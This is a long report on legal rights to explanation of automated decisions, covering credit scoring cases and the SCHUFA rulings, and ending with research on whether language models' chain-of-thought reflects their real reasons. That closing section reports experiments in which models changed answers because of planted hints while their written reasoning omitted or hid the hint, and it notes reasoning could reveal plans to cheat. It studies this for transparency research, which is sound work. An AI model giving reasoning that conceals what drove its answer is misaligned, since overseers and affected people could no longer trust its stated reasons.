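| Main features | "Main parameters" of a ranking (2019) |
| All features | "Segmentation criteria" in Belgian insurance law (2014) |
| How the features combine | "Rationale behind the decision" in the EU's data protection guidelines |
| The whole model | Information about a firm's trading algorithms and systems, under a 2014 directive on financial markets |

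This scheme is sensible for private companies, but Bibal and colleagues acknowledge that it is not enough for public decisions. A public authority must give all the factual and legal grounds for its decision, and a judge must also answer the parties' arguments. An authority that tells someone "missed payments: −20" has given a fact and a weight, but it hasn't named the law that makes missed payments relevant or answered the person's objection that their bank caused the missed payments. In 2020, Bibal and colleagues considered meeting these requirements an unsolved problem, because machine learning systems weren't designed to handle legal grounds and arguments.

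### Guidance in Britain and the United States

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance on explaining AI in May 2020. According to *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, the idea came from a 2017 review of how to grow the British AI industry, in a recommendation meant to support the uptake of AI. The ICO also consulted citizens' juries. When it released the draft guidance, it reported that most jurors thought an AI system's explanation should be similar to a human's in situations where a human would normally give one.

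The guidance may be the most careful translation of the period, because it doesn't expect one calculation to do everything. It describes six kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What the person learns |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system produced this result |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which data went into the decision |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated similar people alike |
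| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is |
| Impact | What the decision could mean for the person and for society |

Only the rationale explanation depends mainly on explaining the model's calculations. To give it, the organisation identifies the most important features and interactions, puts them into everyday language and relates them to the person's circumstances. For black-box models, ICO's *Part 2* covers supplementary tools that extract parts of a model's workings. The responsibility explanation needs no calculation and may be the most useful for someone who wants to challenge a decision.

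The fairness explanation is more vulnerable. An organisation can give it by showing that a similar person of a different ethnicity would have received the same decision. The postcode lender could truthfully say this to every applicant it refused. Under the guidance, organisations should also look for hidden proxies, but they can choose which explanations to give. They may also withhold details such as feature weightings if they record why.

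The guidance isn't a statutory code, and the ICO has had it under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

In August 2020 the US standards agency NIST published a draft on explainable AI by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020). It followed a 2019 executive order that, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020), asked for technical standards reflecting federal priorities for innovation and public trust. The draft proposed four principles (reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems*). First, a system should give evidence or reasons for all its outputs. Second, users should be able to understand these explanations. Third, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced its outputs. Fourth, the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it is confident enough in its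 output.

The third principle, *explanation accuracy*, means the same thing as faithfulness. It improves on guidance that requires only understandable reasons. The Commerce Department's account of the census question would have met the first two principles but not the third.

But a lender could meet all four principles and still have bad reasons for refusing an applicant. If its model refused people for being Capricorns, the lender could report that reason clearly and accurately. None of the principles requires the reasons to be lawful or gives the applicant a way to challenge them.

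The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), is weaker. It replaced "all outputs" with "outputs and/or processes" and added that some AI systems may not need explanations. A company could apparently satisfy the new wording with general documentation, without giving reasons for individual results.

The paper cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the GDPR as examples of laws that require explanations. Both are among the less demanding options, since the Act covers only the factors behind a credit score and Article 13 applies before any decision has been made.

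### A housing defence based on inputs

In August 2019 HUD, the US housing department, proposed a defence to disparate impact claims that was the clearest attempt to put a bad translation into law. A landlord, lender or insurer could defend its model by showing that no input was a substitute or close proxy for a protected trait and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. A second proposed defence protected companies that used a model from a recognised outside supplier.

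Checking inputs one at a time misses proxies that a model can form by combining them. Suppose a model has 101 yes-or-no inputs, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes to each, with answers independent within each group. Guessing a person's group from a single input would be right only 60% of the time, so no input looks like a close proxy. Guessing from the majority of all 101 answers would be right about 98% of the time. A model trained on these inputs could therefore treat the groups almost as differently as if it had a column for group membership.

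HUD dropped the input-by-input defence from its final rule of September 2020. The replacement defence covered policies meant to predict an outcome and depended on whether the predicted outcome itself had a disparate impact. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the rule in October, before it took effect.

### What courts asked for

Courts were meanwhile deciding cases about automated scores, and they asked for rather different things from the authors of the guidelines.

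In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen his COMPAS risk score, although the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores, but a score can't determine the sentence, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry warnings, including that trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how the factors are weighed and that the scores are based on data about groups.

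Kirat and colleagues interpret the ruling as a general requirement of explainability that helps judges assess the score. This seems too generous, because the warning tells judges that the explanation is missing. The court did insist that the judge give reasons, but it did not require an explanation of the score.

The Houston teachers' case (2017) went better for the people being scored. The school district rated teachers with a private company's software, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over a low rating. As Kirat and colleagues summarise the ruling, teachers could not exercise their right to due process without the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. They call this a constitutional right to explainability, but the judge only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the district settled. He also didn't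 order the company to reveal its secrets, and thought the proper remedy for a policy based on unverifiable scores was to end the policy.

The teachers wanted to recalculate their scores and find mistakes. A feature attribution wouldn't have let them do that, because it would have explained a wrong score just as well as a right one.

In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to combine data from different agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because people might adapt their behaviour. The court found that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court could not check how the system worked, or even whether the government had correctly described what kind of system it was. People also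 weren't automatically told that the system had flagged them.

### Attempts at repair

Researchers knew that lawyers and engineers were misunderstanding each other. In 2018 the FAT/ML community started a larger conference, FAT*, with "translation tutorials" in which specialists explained their field's concepts to people from other fields. In one of the first, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan presented 21 definitions of fairness and the political choices behind them. Such a talk makes it harder to treat one formula as the legal concept of discrimination, but a year later Xiang and Raji still found the same mistakes in machine learning papers.

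In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas separated two problems with models. A model is *inscrutable* if people can't follow its rules, and *nonintuitive* if they can follow the rules but can't see why those rules make sense. Explanation methods address only the first problem. If a lender tells an applicant that the make of her phone lowered her score, she understands the statement but still can't judge whether the reason was fair.

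To judge that, someone has to know why the lender collected data on phones, what outcome it was predicting and which alternatives it rejected. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted developers to document their choices and the law to give outsiders access to the records. This recovers part of what lawyers call justification, and the records can also reveal intent.

Two proposals turned this into routine practice. In 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced *model cards*, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. According to Kirat and colleagues, practitioners increasingly adopted them. In 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji, Smart and colleagues, proposed a procedure for internal audits. Before launch, a team inside the company sets the scope of the audit, maps who is involved, collects documents, tests the system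 and weighs the risks. Internal auditors can see training data and early versions that a company would not show outsiders.

The obvious weakness of internal audits is the auditors' lack of independence. The company employs them and can keep their report to itself. It may also have a reason not to look very hard, because once an audit shows that a model rejects one group far more often than others, managers can no longer say they didn't know. Documentation will probably work best where a company that can't produce its records has to carry the burden of proof, as the EU's liability experts proposed.

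### Did bad translation shape the rules?

If the translation of legal concepts into machine learning shaped the early accountability rules, we would expect those rules to borrow from the new explanation methods and to fail where those methods depart from the law. The table compares the main documents on explanation to help assess the rival theories.

| Document | Binding | What it wants explained | Secrecy | Older source |
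|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakopoulos and colleagues, 2016 | No | Decisions and data, in non-technical terms | Suggests a designated auditor for sensitive information | None named |
| ACM US Public Policy Council, 2017 | No | Procedures and specific decisions | Can justify limiting access to data | Privacy principles |
| Premier ministre, 2017 | Yes | Parameters and weighting in the person's case | Protected secrets exempt | French data law of 1978 |
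| EU expert group, 2019 | No | Decisions, "to the extent possible" | Business models and intellectual property need not always be public | EU Charter of Fundamental Rights |
| ICO and Turing Institute, 2020 | No | Six kinds of explanation | Companies may withhold detail if they record why | GDPR |
| Phillips and colleagues, 2020 draft | No | All outputs | Not in the four principles | Final version cites credit reporting law and GDPR |

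Much of the wording comes from older law. France's 1978 data protection law already gave people a right to know and contest the "reasoning" in automated processing whose results were used against them. According to *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), the French data protection authority played a major part in the near abandonment of that right around 1990. The phrases "principal reasons" in US credit law and "logic involved" in the GDPR also predate the new explanation methods. Simson Garfinkel, who co-chaired the ACM's working group, wrote in American Scientist (2017) that the group's principles were modelled on forty years of privacy practice. Lawmakers could have written "parameters and their weighting" without knowing of LIME, which appeared only months before the French Act.

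Trade secrecy best explains the American court cases, and government secrecy best explains the Dutch one. Rudin's short rule list suggests that COMPAS didn't have to be opaque. Secrecy was also increasing. Garfinkel describes an ACM panel at which the forensic investigator Geoff Cohen said that many companies had responded to weaker patent law and stronger trade secret law in the US by hiding their algorithms.

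However, secrecy and translation are partly related causes. Companies had reason to prefer a method that kept the model secret, as counterfactual explanations do, over one that gave applicants more information.

Research incentives explain the tools better than they explain the rules. Engineers wanted to find faults and DARPA wanted to help operators, so researchers built methods for the people who develop and run the systems. But apart from the British guidance, the documents in the table hardly depend on any particular tool.

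Bad translation therefore played a smaller role. It clearly shaped HUD's proposed defence, which never took effect, and parts of the British guidance, which isn't binding. It matters more after a rule is in force, when a company with a neural network has to choose a method and a baseline before it can state its "main parameters". It is hard to say how much harm this did, because companies seldom publish those choices. The drafting record is also thin outside France, so bad translation could have influenced the drafters without leaving a trace in the text.

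A right to explanation can fail because people don't know an algorithm was used. The French government's original bill didn't require authorities to tell them, so the Senate added that duty over the government's objection. In 2018 senators wanted to void decisions that lacked this notice, but the government accepted the penalty only for fully automated decisions.

Ducros and colleagues then tested the rights by sending requests about fourteen algorithms, some as simple as the one in a metro turnstile. They received substantive answers about six, and only the public employment service handed anything over. They also collected 163 court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone relied on the 2016 Act. The argument based on the Act succeeded in one of them. All but two of the rulings concerned welfare payments, and one lawyer had brought roughly 90% of the cases.

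In a typical case, a risk score selected a household for a check, an inspector examined the file, and the authority demanded money back. The courts held that the demand was based on the inspector's findings, not the algorithm, so the Act didn't apply. Ducros and colleagues object that without the score there would have been no check, and so no demand. The score was therefore a but-for cause, but the judges required a closer connection, as courts often do. In five rulings, the judges also faulted the claimant for failing to prove that an algorithm was involved, even though the authority hadn't disclosed this.

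## 2021 to 2026: courts and regulators decide what an explanation must contain

In the French welfare cases, judges treated the inspector's findings as the decision and the risk score as a step towards it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated credit scores differently in December 2023. In 2025 it settled the argument from 2017 over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Germany's highest civil court ruled in October 2026 on what a credit agency still had to tell people about their scores. US lenders' legal duty stayed the same throughout, although the consumer bureau issued and then withdrew guidance on complex models.

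### A score can be the decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, says it holds data on about 68 million people, which is nearly the whole adult population. The consumer federation vzbv quotes this figure in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026).

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but called the elements of the calculation and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

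The CJEU read "decision" in the GDPR broadly, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to sign a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA had denied making any automated decisions, which would have exempted it from the GDPR's duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Nobody would then have had to explain the score to the loan applicant, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

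Such scoring is therefore forbidden unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, and the person gains the safeguards that go with it.

The test is causal but differs from the but-for test. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and would have refused 30 of the 98 anyway because of their income. The score plays a determining role in the bank's practice, but it is a but-for cause of only 68 refusals. The CJEU didn't say how an applicant could prove she was one of the 68, and German courts spent the next three years on that question.

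### The procedure and principles actually applied

In the second case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

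A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help it decide what information the agency still had to give her. The expert thought she needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He thought she should also get a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's explanation.

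In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU chose a different standard. A person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

The CJEU's ruling largely settled the dispute between Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who thought Article 15 covered only the general workings of a system, and Selbst and Powles, who interpreted it in light of its purpose. The court reasoned that people are given the information mainly so that they can contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It compared the language versions of "meaningful", as Selbst and Powles had done, and found a "genuine right to an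 explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. Recital 71 still creates no duty by itself, but the court used it to interpret Article 15, which does create one.

The CJEU came closer to agreeing with Wachter and colleagues on their proposed remedy, the counterfactual explanation. It suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. But the suggestion is optional, and it isn't limited to the smallest change that would have helped her. An agency could satisfy it by describing how the result varies with each of several factors.

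The word "actually" may matter more, because it makes faithfulness part of the legal test. An agency that describes equal weights when it used unequal ones has not complied, however clear its letter is. A lender that explains a simple approximation of its model should also fail the test if the approximation gets the applicant's case wrong. The court did not specify how to measure faithfulness. The expert had wanted CK to be able to check the agency's account against other people's scores. She did not gain a general right to do that, so she may need a court or the data protection authority to check the account for her.

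### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see, but can't withhold everything.

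The EU rule differs considerably from *Loomis*, in which secrecy led only to a warning for judges. Secrecy can still limit what the applicant reads, but somebody outside the company can find out whether its explanation is true, if the authority has the staff and expertise to check.

The ruling also weakens one argument for counterfactual explanations, that companies could issue them without disclosing their models to anyone. A company can still send the applicant a counterfactual, but it may have to show a court how it produced that explanation.

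### Germany's four SCHUFA cases

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 and three parallel cases). The claimants had already received fairly detailed letters. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), tables in the letters listed the claimants' scores, the estimated probabilities that they would meet their obligations, and the types of data used, with a default risk for each type. These types included past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year and length of credit history.

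They had no explanation of how the data led to the ratings or how the ratings led to the score. Suppose a letter rates someone's recent credit activity as high risk and her credit history as low risk. She can't tell whether the two roughly cancelled out or one of them determined the result.

*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports on the court's written reasons. If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. In 2014 the same court had treated the weights as a business secret.

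SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden, which had ruled for the claimants in 2025, must now check whether each score was decisive. The claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague. The judges also doubted that the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves, so people may have no right to an explanation of the score they are most likely to have seen.

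The court made it easier for applicants to show that a score caused a refusal. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses a contract shortly afterwards, judges presume that the score was the reason. Beata Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" in a guest commentary, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026). Before the ruling, applicants had to prove what had happened inside a bank whose records they couldn't see. According to Rijo, the court named six appeal courts that had demanded too much of applicants.

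A German court changed who has to prove causation, as the EU's liability experts had proposed in 2019. This is probably the better solution, because the bank, unlike the applicant, could run a but-for test by putting a higher score through its own approval process.

Hubrig objects that people gain the right only after they have lost a loan or a flat, so it helps them limit damage rather than control their data. The GDPR partly supports this objection. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information when they obtain someone's data, before any refusal, and the CJEU has held that these duties and the Article 15 right of access form a whole. But all three articles tie the information to automated decisions ("at least in those cases"), and SCHUFA's score counts as a decision only if another company relies on it heavily. The German reading is therefore defensible, but it leaves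 people with little information if they want to correct a problem before applying for a mortgage.

In spring 2026 SCHUFA began replacing the disputed scoring model with a score based on twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent. If the new score predicts repayment about as well, the old one didn't need to be so opaque. Rudin made the same argument about COMPAS. By June, vzbv was reporting complaints from consumers that the new score was hard to follow.

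### Which translations survived

The European courts confirmed several early ideas about explanation without adopting any single method. They accepted that a statement of how different inputs would have changed the result can be a legal explanation, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had argued. In the German cases, they also accepted an account of factors and weights, which resembles the standard Goodman and Flaxman proposed in 2016. The CJEU required explanations to be faithful, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues had wanted.

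The CJEU held that disclosing an algorithm is not the same as explaining it. The expert in Vienna wanted CK to have the formula, much as the Houston teachers had wanted the equations behind their ratings. The CJEU instead required that CK get an explanation she could understand, and left the formula for a court to examine if necessary.

None of these rulings approves LIME, SHAP or saliency maps. The German duty to explain weights also leaves a company free to choose the baseline, which can change the attribution. SCHUFA might be able to report its weights easily if its score is a sum of ratings. A company using a neural network would first have to choose an attribution method, and the applicant could then dispute whether the resulting weights are the ones "actually applied".

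### New rights to explanation in EU legislation

EU legislators had already gone further than the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation.

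Article 86 applies whenever someone decides "on the basis of the output", even if the decision isn't fully automated, so a company can't avoid it by having an employee sign the letter. This answers one of Edwards and Veale's main complaints about Article 22. Article 86 also requires an explanation of what part the system played in the procedure. No attribution method can supply that, because it depends on how people used the system. An inspector who opened a file because of a risk score would presumably have to say so.

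The right is unlikely to matter much before 2 December 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for this group of high-risk systems to that date, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Refused borrowers will mostly rely on the new Consumer Credit Directive rather than Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the directive displaces it for credit scoring. From 20 November 2026, the directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

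The directive makes all of this part of a right to human intervention, which is close to what the European Parliament wanted when it negotiated the GDPR. A loan officer who has to explain and reconsider a refusal can respond to objections that a list of factors doesn't address, but lenders may not give the officer the knowledge and authority to do so.

Germany's bill implementing the directive also included a new rule on scoring, which took effect on the same day. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that the draft banned the use of address data without exception. Under the previous law, a score could use addresses if it also used other data and the person had been told. Such a ban would stop the lender described earlier from using postcodes, although a model can often infer similar information from a combination of other inputs.

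Companies are now looking for tools that satisfy these laws, and some of the advice repeats old mistakes. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) score ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties and combine the scores into a measure of how well each method might support compliance. They asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then revised all of them after reviewing the literature. LIME gets 1 for stability. SHAP gets 5 both for naming only features that influence the output and for leaving out only irrelevant ones, at least when the SHAP values are exact.

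Those two top marks are hard to accept, because *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had already proved that even exact Shapley values can mislead about which features matter. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores aren't proof of compliance, but a company that chose SHAP because of those scores could still send applicants reasons that played no part in the decision.

### Guidance that came and went in the United States

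The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) moved towards a faithfulness requirement and then dropped it. In a May 2022 circular, it told lenders that a model's complexity doesn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A footnote added that lenders who explained a model by approximating it still had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, which the bureau thought might be impossible for less interpretable models.

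In September 2023, a second circular addressed lenders that had been picking reasons from the official sample form even when none of them fitted. The bureau explained that if a lender refuses someone because its model counted her profession against her, it probably can't write that her income was insufficient, even if it thinks the two are related. "Purchasing history" would also probably be too vague if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she had bought and where. This removed some of the flexibility the bureau had advertised in 2020.

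In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B didn't change, so a lender that invents a reason still breaks the law. But the bureau no longer tells lenders they must be able to check their approximations, so lenders are freer to argue that a rough method is accurate enough.

Colorado tried to extend the idea beyond credit. Its 2024 AI law used a phrase from credit law, requiring companies to give the "principal reason or reasons" for adverse decisions in areas such as employment and housing. Companies also had to describe how far an AI system had contributed to the decision. The legislature postponed the AI law in 2025 and returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189.

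The US rules require less detail than the CJEU does, but a refused borrower there gets the reasons, or at least a notice that she can ask for them, within 30 days. In Germany she first has to know that SCHUFA was involved and ask it for an explanation, and she may end up in court for years.

### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

The CJEU based the right to explanation on *contestability*, a person's ability to challenge a decision and get it reviewed or overturned. There is little evidence that explanations improve this ability.

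Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or regulators challenged an algorithmic decision. The cases came from 19 countries and covered areas such as employment, credit, housing and public benefits. He recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained about the system. "Full" access meant the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

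| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still pending | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the resolved cases with at least some access, 93% succeeded. All six failed claims with full access were against online platforms, which Section 230, a US statute, protects from liability for what users post.

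Stewart says the gap between 9% and 93% doesn't show that access causes success. Strong cases attract better lawyers, who obtain more evidence, and weak ones may end before anyone has to disclose anything. Some of his cases also came from published enforcement actions and settlements, where challengers had usually won. This helps explain why 85% of all resolved cases succeeded.

Some of the link between access and success may also come from how Stewart defined access. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Challengers with a specific claim are more likely to win anyway. Stewart coded all the cases himself. Only 11 cases without access had ended, and 17 were pending. If all 17 succeeded and all 31 pending cases with access failed, the success rates would be 64%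 without access and 72% with it.

In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023), the US employment regulator obtained a $365,000 settlement after comparing results across many applicants and showing that a company's hiring software systematically rejected older ones. An accurate explanation of one refusal might have mentioned age, but the company had no reason to volunteer it.

Lawyers who look at explanation methods also tend to ask what a person could do with them. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an imaginary credit decision, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants with a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. They didn't agree that any of the methods complied with the GDPR, and judged each mainly by whether it would help someone exercise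 her rights. The sample of nine questionnaires and six interviews is too small to show what lawyers in general think. Still, if specialists in law and AI struggle to understand a SHAP chart, most people who are refused credit will too.

### Errors nearby and errors in her own case

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, offer a more precise account of what is missing. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, *p̂*(*x*) the model's estimate, and *τ* the lender's threshold. The lender wants to approve people when *p*(*x*) > *τ*, but it has only the estimate, and it may have recorded *x* wrongly. They distinguish four things that a refused applicant might show, from strongest to weakest:

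| What she shows | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|
| She would in fact have repaid | Facts about her that the model ignored and that outweigh the rest |
| Her true features warrant approval by the lender's own standard | A wrong entry in her file, or equally good models that disagree about her |
| The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | A counterfactual, or a short rule that fixes the prediction, combined with common sense |
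| The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar to her | LIME combined with common sense |

Explanation methods cover only the last two rows. In a hypothetical example, an applicant asks to borrow £10,000, and the model gives her a 0.62 chance of repaying, below the threshold of 0.65. LIME shows that asking for more money would have raised her score, and at £12,000 the model gives 0.66. A larger loan should be harder to repay, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong. But this doesn't show that her refusal was wrong, because the true probabilities could be 0.62 for the smaller loan and 0.58 for the larger one. In that case, the model is wrong only about the larger loan, and the lender was right to refuse the smaller one.

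This argument is convincing, and it explains why LIME helped engineers debug models but never led to successful appeals. An applicant needs to find an error in her own case, whereas errors in similar cases are also useful for debugging.

The stronger kinds of evidence also have problems. Freiesleben and colleagues think a lender should reverse a refusal if other equally well-supported models would have approved the applicant. A lender could answer that it has to choose some model, and that applicants close to the threshold will always get different results from different models. Approving everyone whom any good model approves would in effect lower the threshold. This objection is reasonable for an applicant at 0.64. It is much weaker when equally accurate models put the same applicant at 0.40 and 0.80, because her refusal then depended on the lender's choice of model, which had nothing to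 do with her.

They also take the lender's standards as given and test only whether the lender applied them correctly. Much of discrimination law concerns whether the standards themselves are acceptable.

### Letting people question the model

A company that sends an explanation decides which facts go in it. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find errors in data. The earlier applicant whose income the lender had recorded wrongly was lucky that the explanation mentioned income. If the lender had instead recorded the age of her oldest account wrongly, and a change in income was still the smallest change that would have helped, the explanation would not have shown her the mistake.

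They propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing. Stewart proposes a similar right of "counterfactual interrogation", available before anyone files a lawsuit. The applicant would send altered inputs and see whether the result changes, and the company would not have to disclose the model's internals. This would let the person affected run the but-for test themselves, and courts already know how to use that kind of evidence.

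Companies will want a low limit on the number of queries, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or learn how to cheat it. But an applicant who doesn't know where the error is needs many queries. A regulator or licensed representative could make more queries on behalf of a group of applicants. That would also help reveal the postcode lender's pattern of refusals, which shows up only across many applicants.

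Górski doubts that better technical explanations can solve the problem. He distinguishes how a system reached a result from the grounds for defending it, and wants the right to explanation to include a legal justification. Otherwise, he argues, companies comply on paper while applicants gain nothing they can use. An applicant might learn that her age of 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal, or that the lender would have approved her at 50, but still not know whether the lender was allowed to consider her age.

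Lenders could write persuasive justifications for decisions they made on other grounds, as the Commerce Department did with the census question. The CJEU guards against this by requiring an explanation of what was "actually applied", so a justification should add to a faithful explanation, not replace it. The justification would have a definite standard to address, because the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A lender whose model uses the make of an applicant's phone would have to argue that this counts as such information.

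## 2023 to 2026: treating a frontier model's written reasoning as its reasons

A language model could write that argument in seconds. Given a loan application, it can list the missed payments, cite the rule on relevant financial information and conclude that the lender should refuse. Researchers call the working a model writes out before its answer its *chain of thought*. It looks much more like the reasons a court expects than a list of SHAP values does, because it names considerations in sentences an opponent can quote. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether this text describes what produced the answer.

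### How a model writes its working

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the question *x* and everything written so far, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. If *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ are the tokens of the chain of thought and *a* is the answer, the program draws

*cₜ* from P(*cₜ* | *x*, *c*₁, …, *cₜ*₋₁), and then *a* from P(*a* | *x*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ)

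The chain of thought is therefore one of the inputs to the answer, unlike an attribution score, which someone calculates after the decision. But the question is also an input. If a loan officer has written "I doubt she'll repay" at the top of the file, that remark can push the model towards a refusal even if the chain of thought discusses only missed payments.

OpenAI trains its models to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that if only the final answer is rewarded, training puts no direct pressure on the written reasoning to look acceptable. The reasoning may contain things the answer would leave out, such as a plan to cheat.

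They also explain why models can't do some tasks without written reasoning. A transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. Only the written text carries a result from a late layer back to an early one, so a long enough series of steps has to go through the text. On easier tasks, a model may write out steps it doesn't need.

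### Planting a hint

A simple experiment is to run the model on the file with the loan officer's remark and again without it. If the decision changes, the remark was a but-for cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and co-authors arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever answer the model had picked.

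In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' chains of thought, or reworded them, and checked whether the answers changed. On some tasks the answers depended heavily on the written reasoning, and on others they mostly did not. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, though, the result is ambiguous. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives 12 as the square root of 144. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't change the answer, perhaps because the model can also recall the answer directly. The deleted step may still have contributed to the original answer, as in the case of the stabbing and the shooting.

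In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the figures people usually quote from that work. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed account isn't necessarily accurate.

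Young repeated the experiment on twelve models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three AI judges.

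| What the hint told the model about the wrong answer | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
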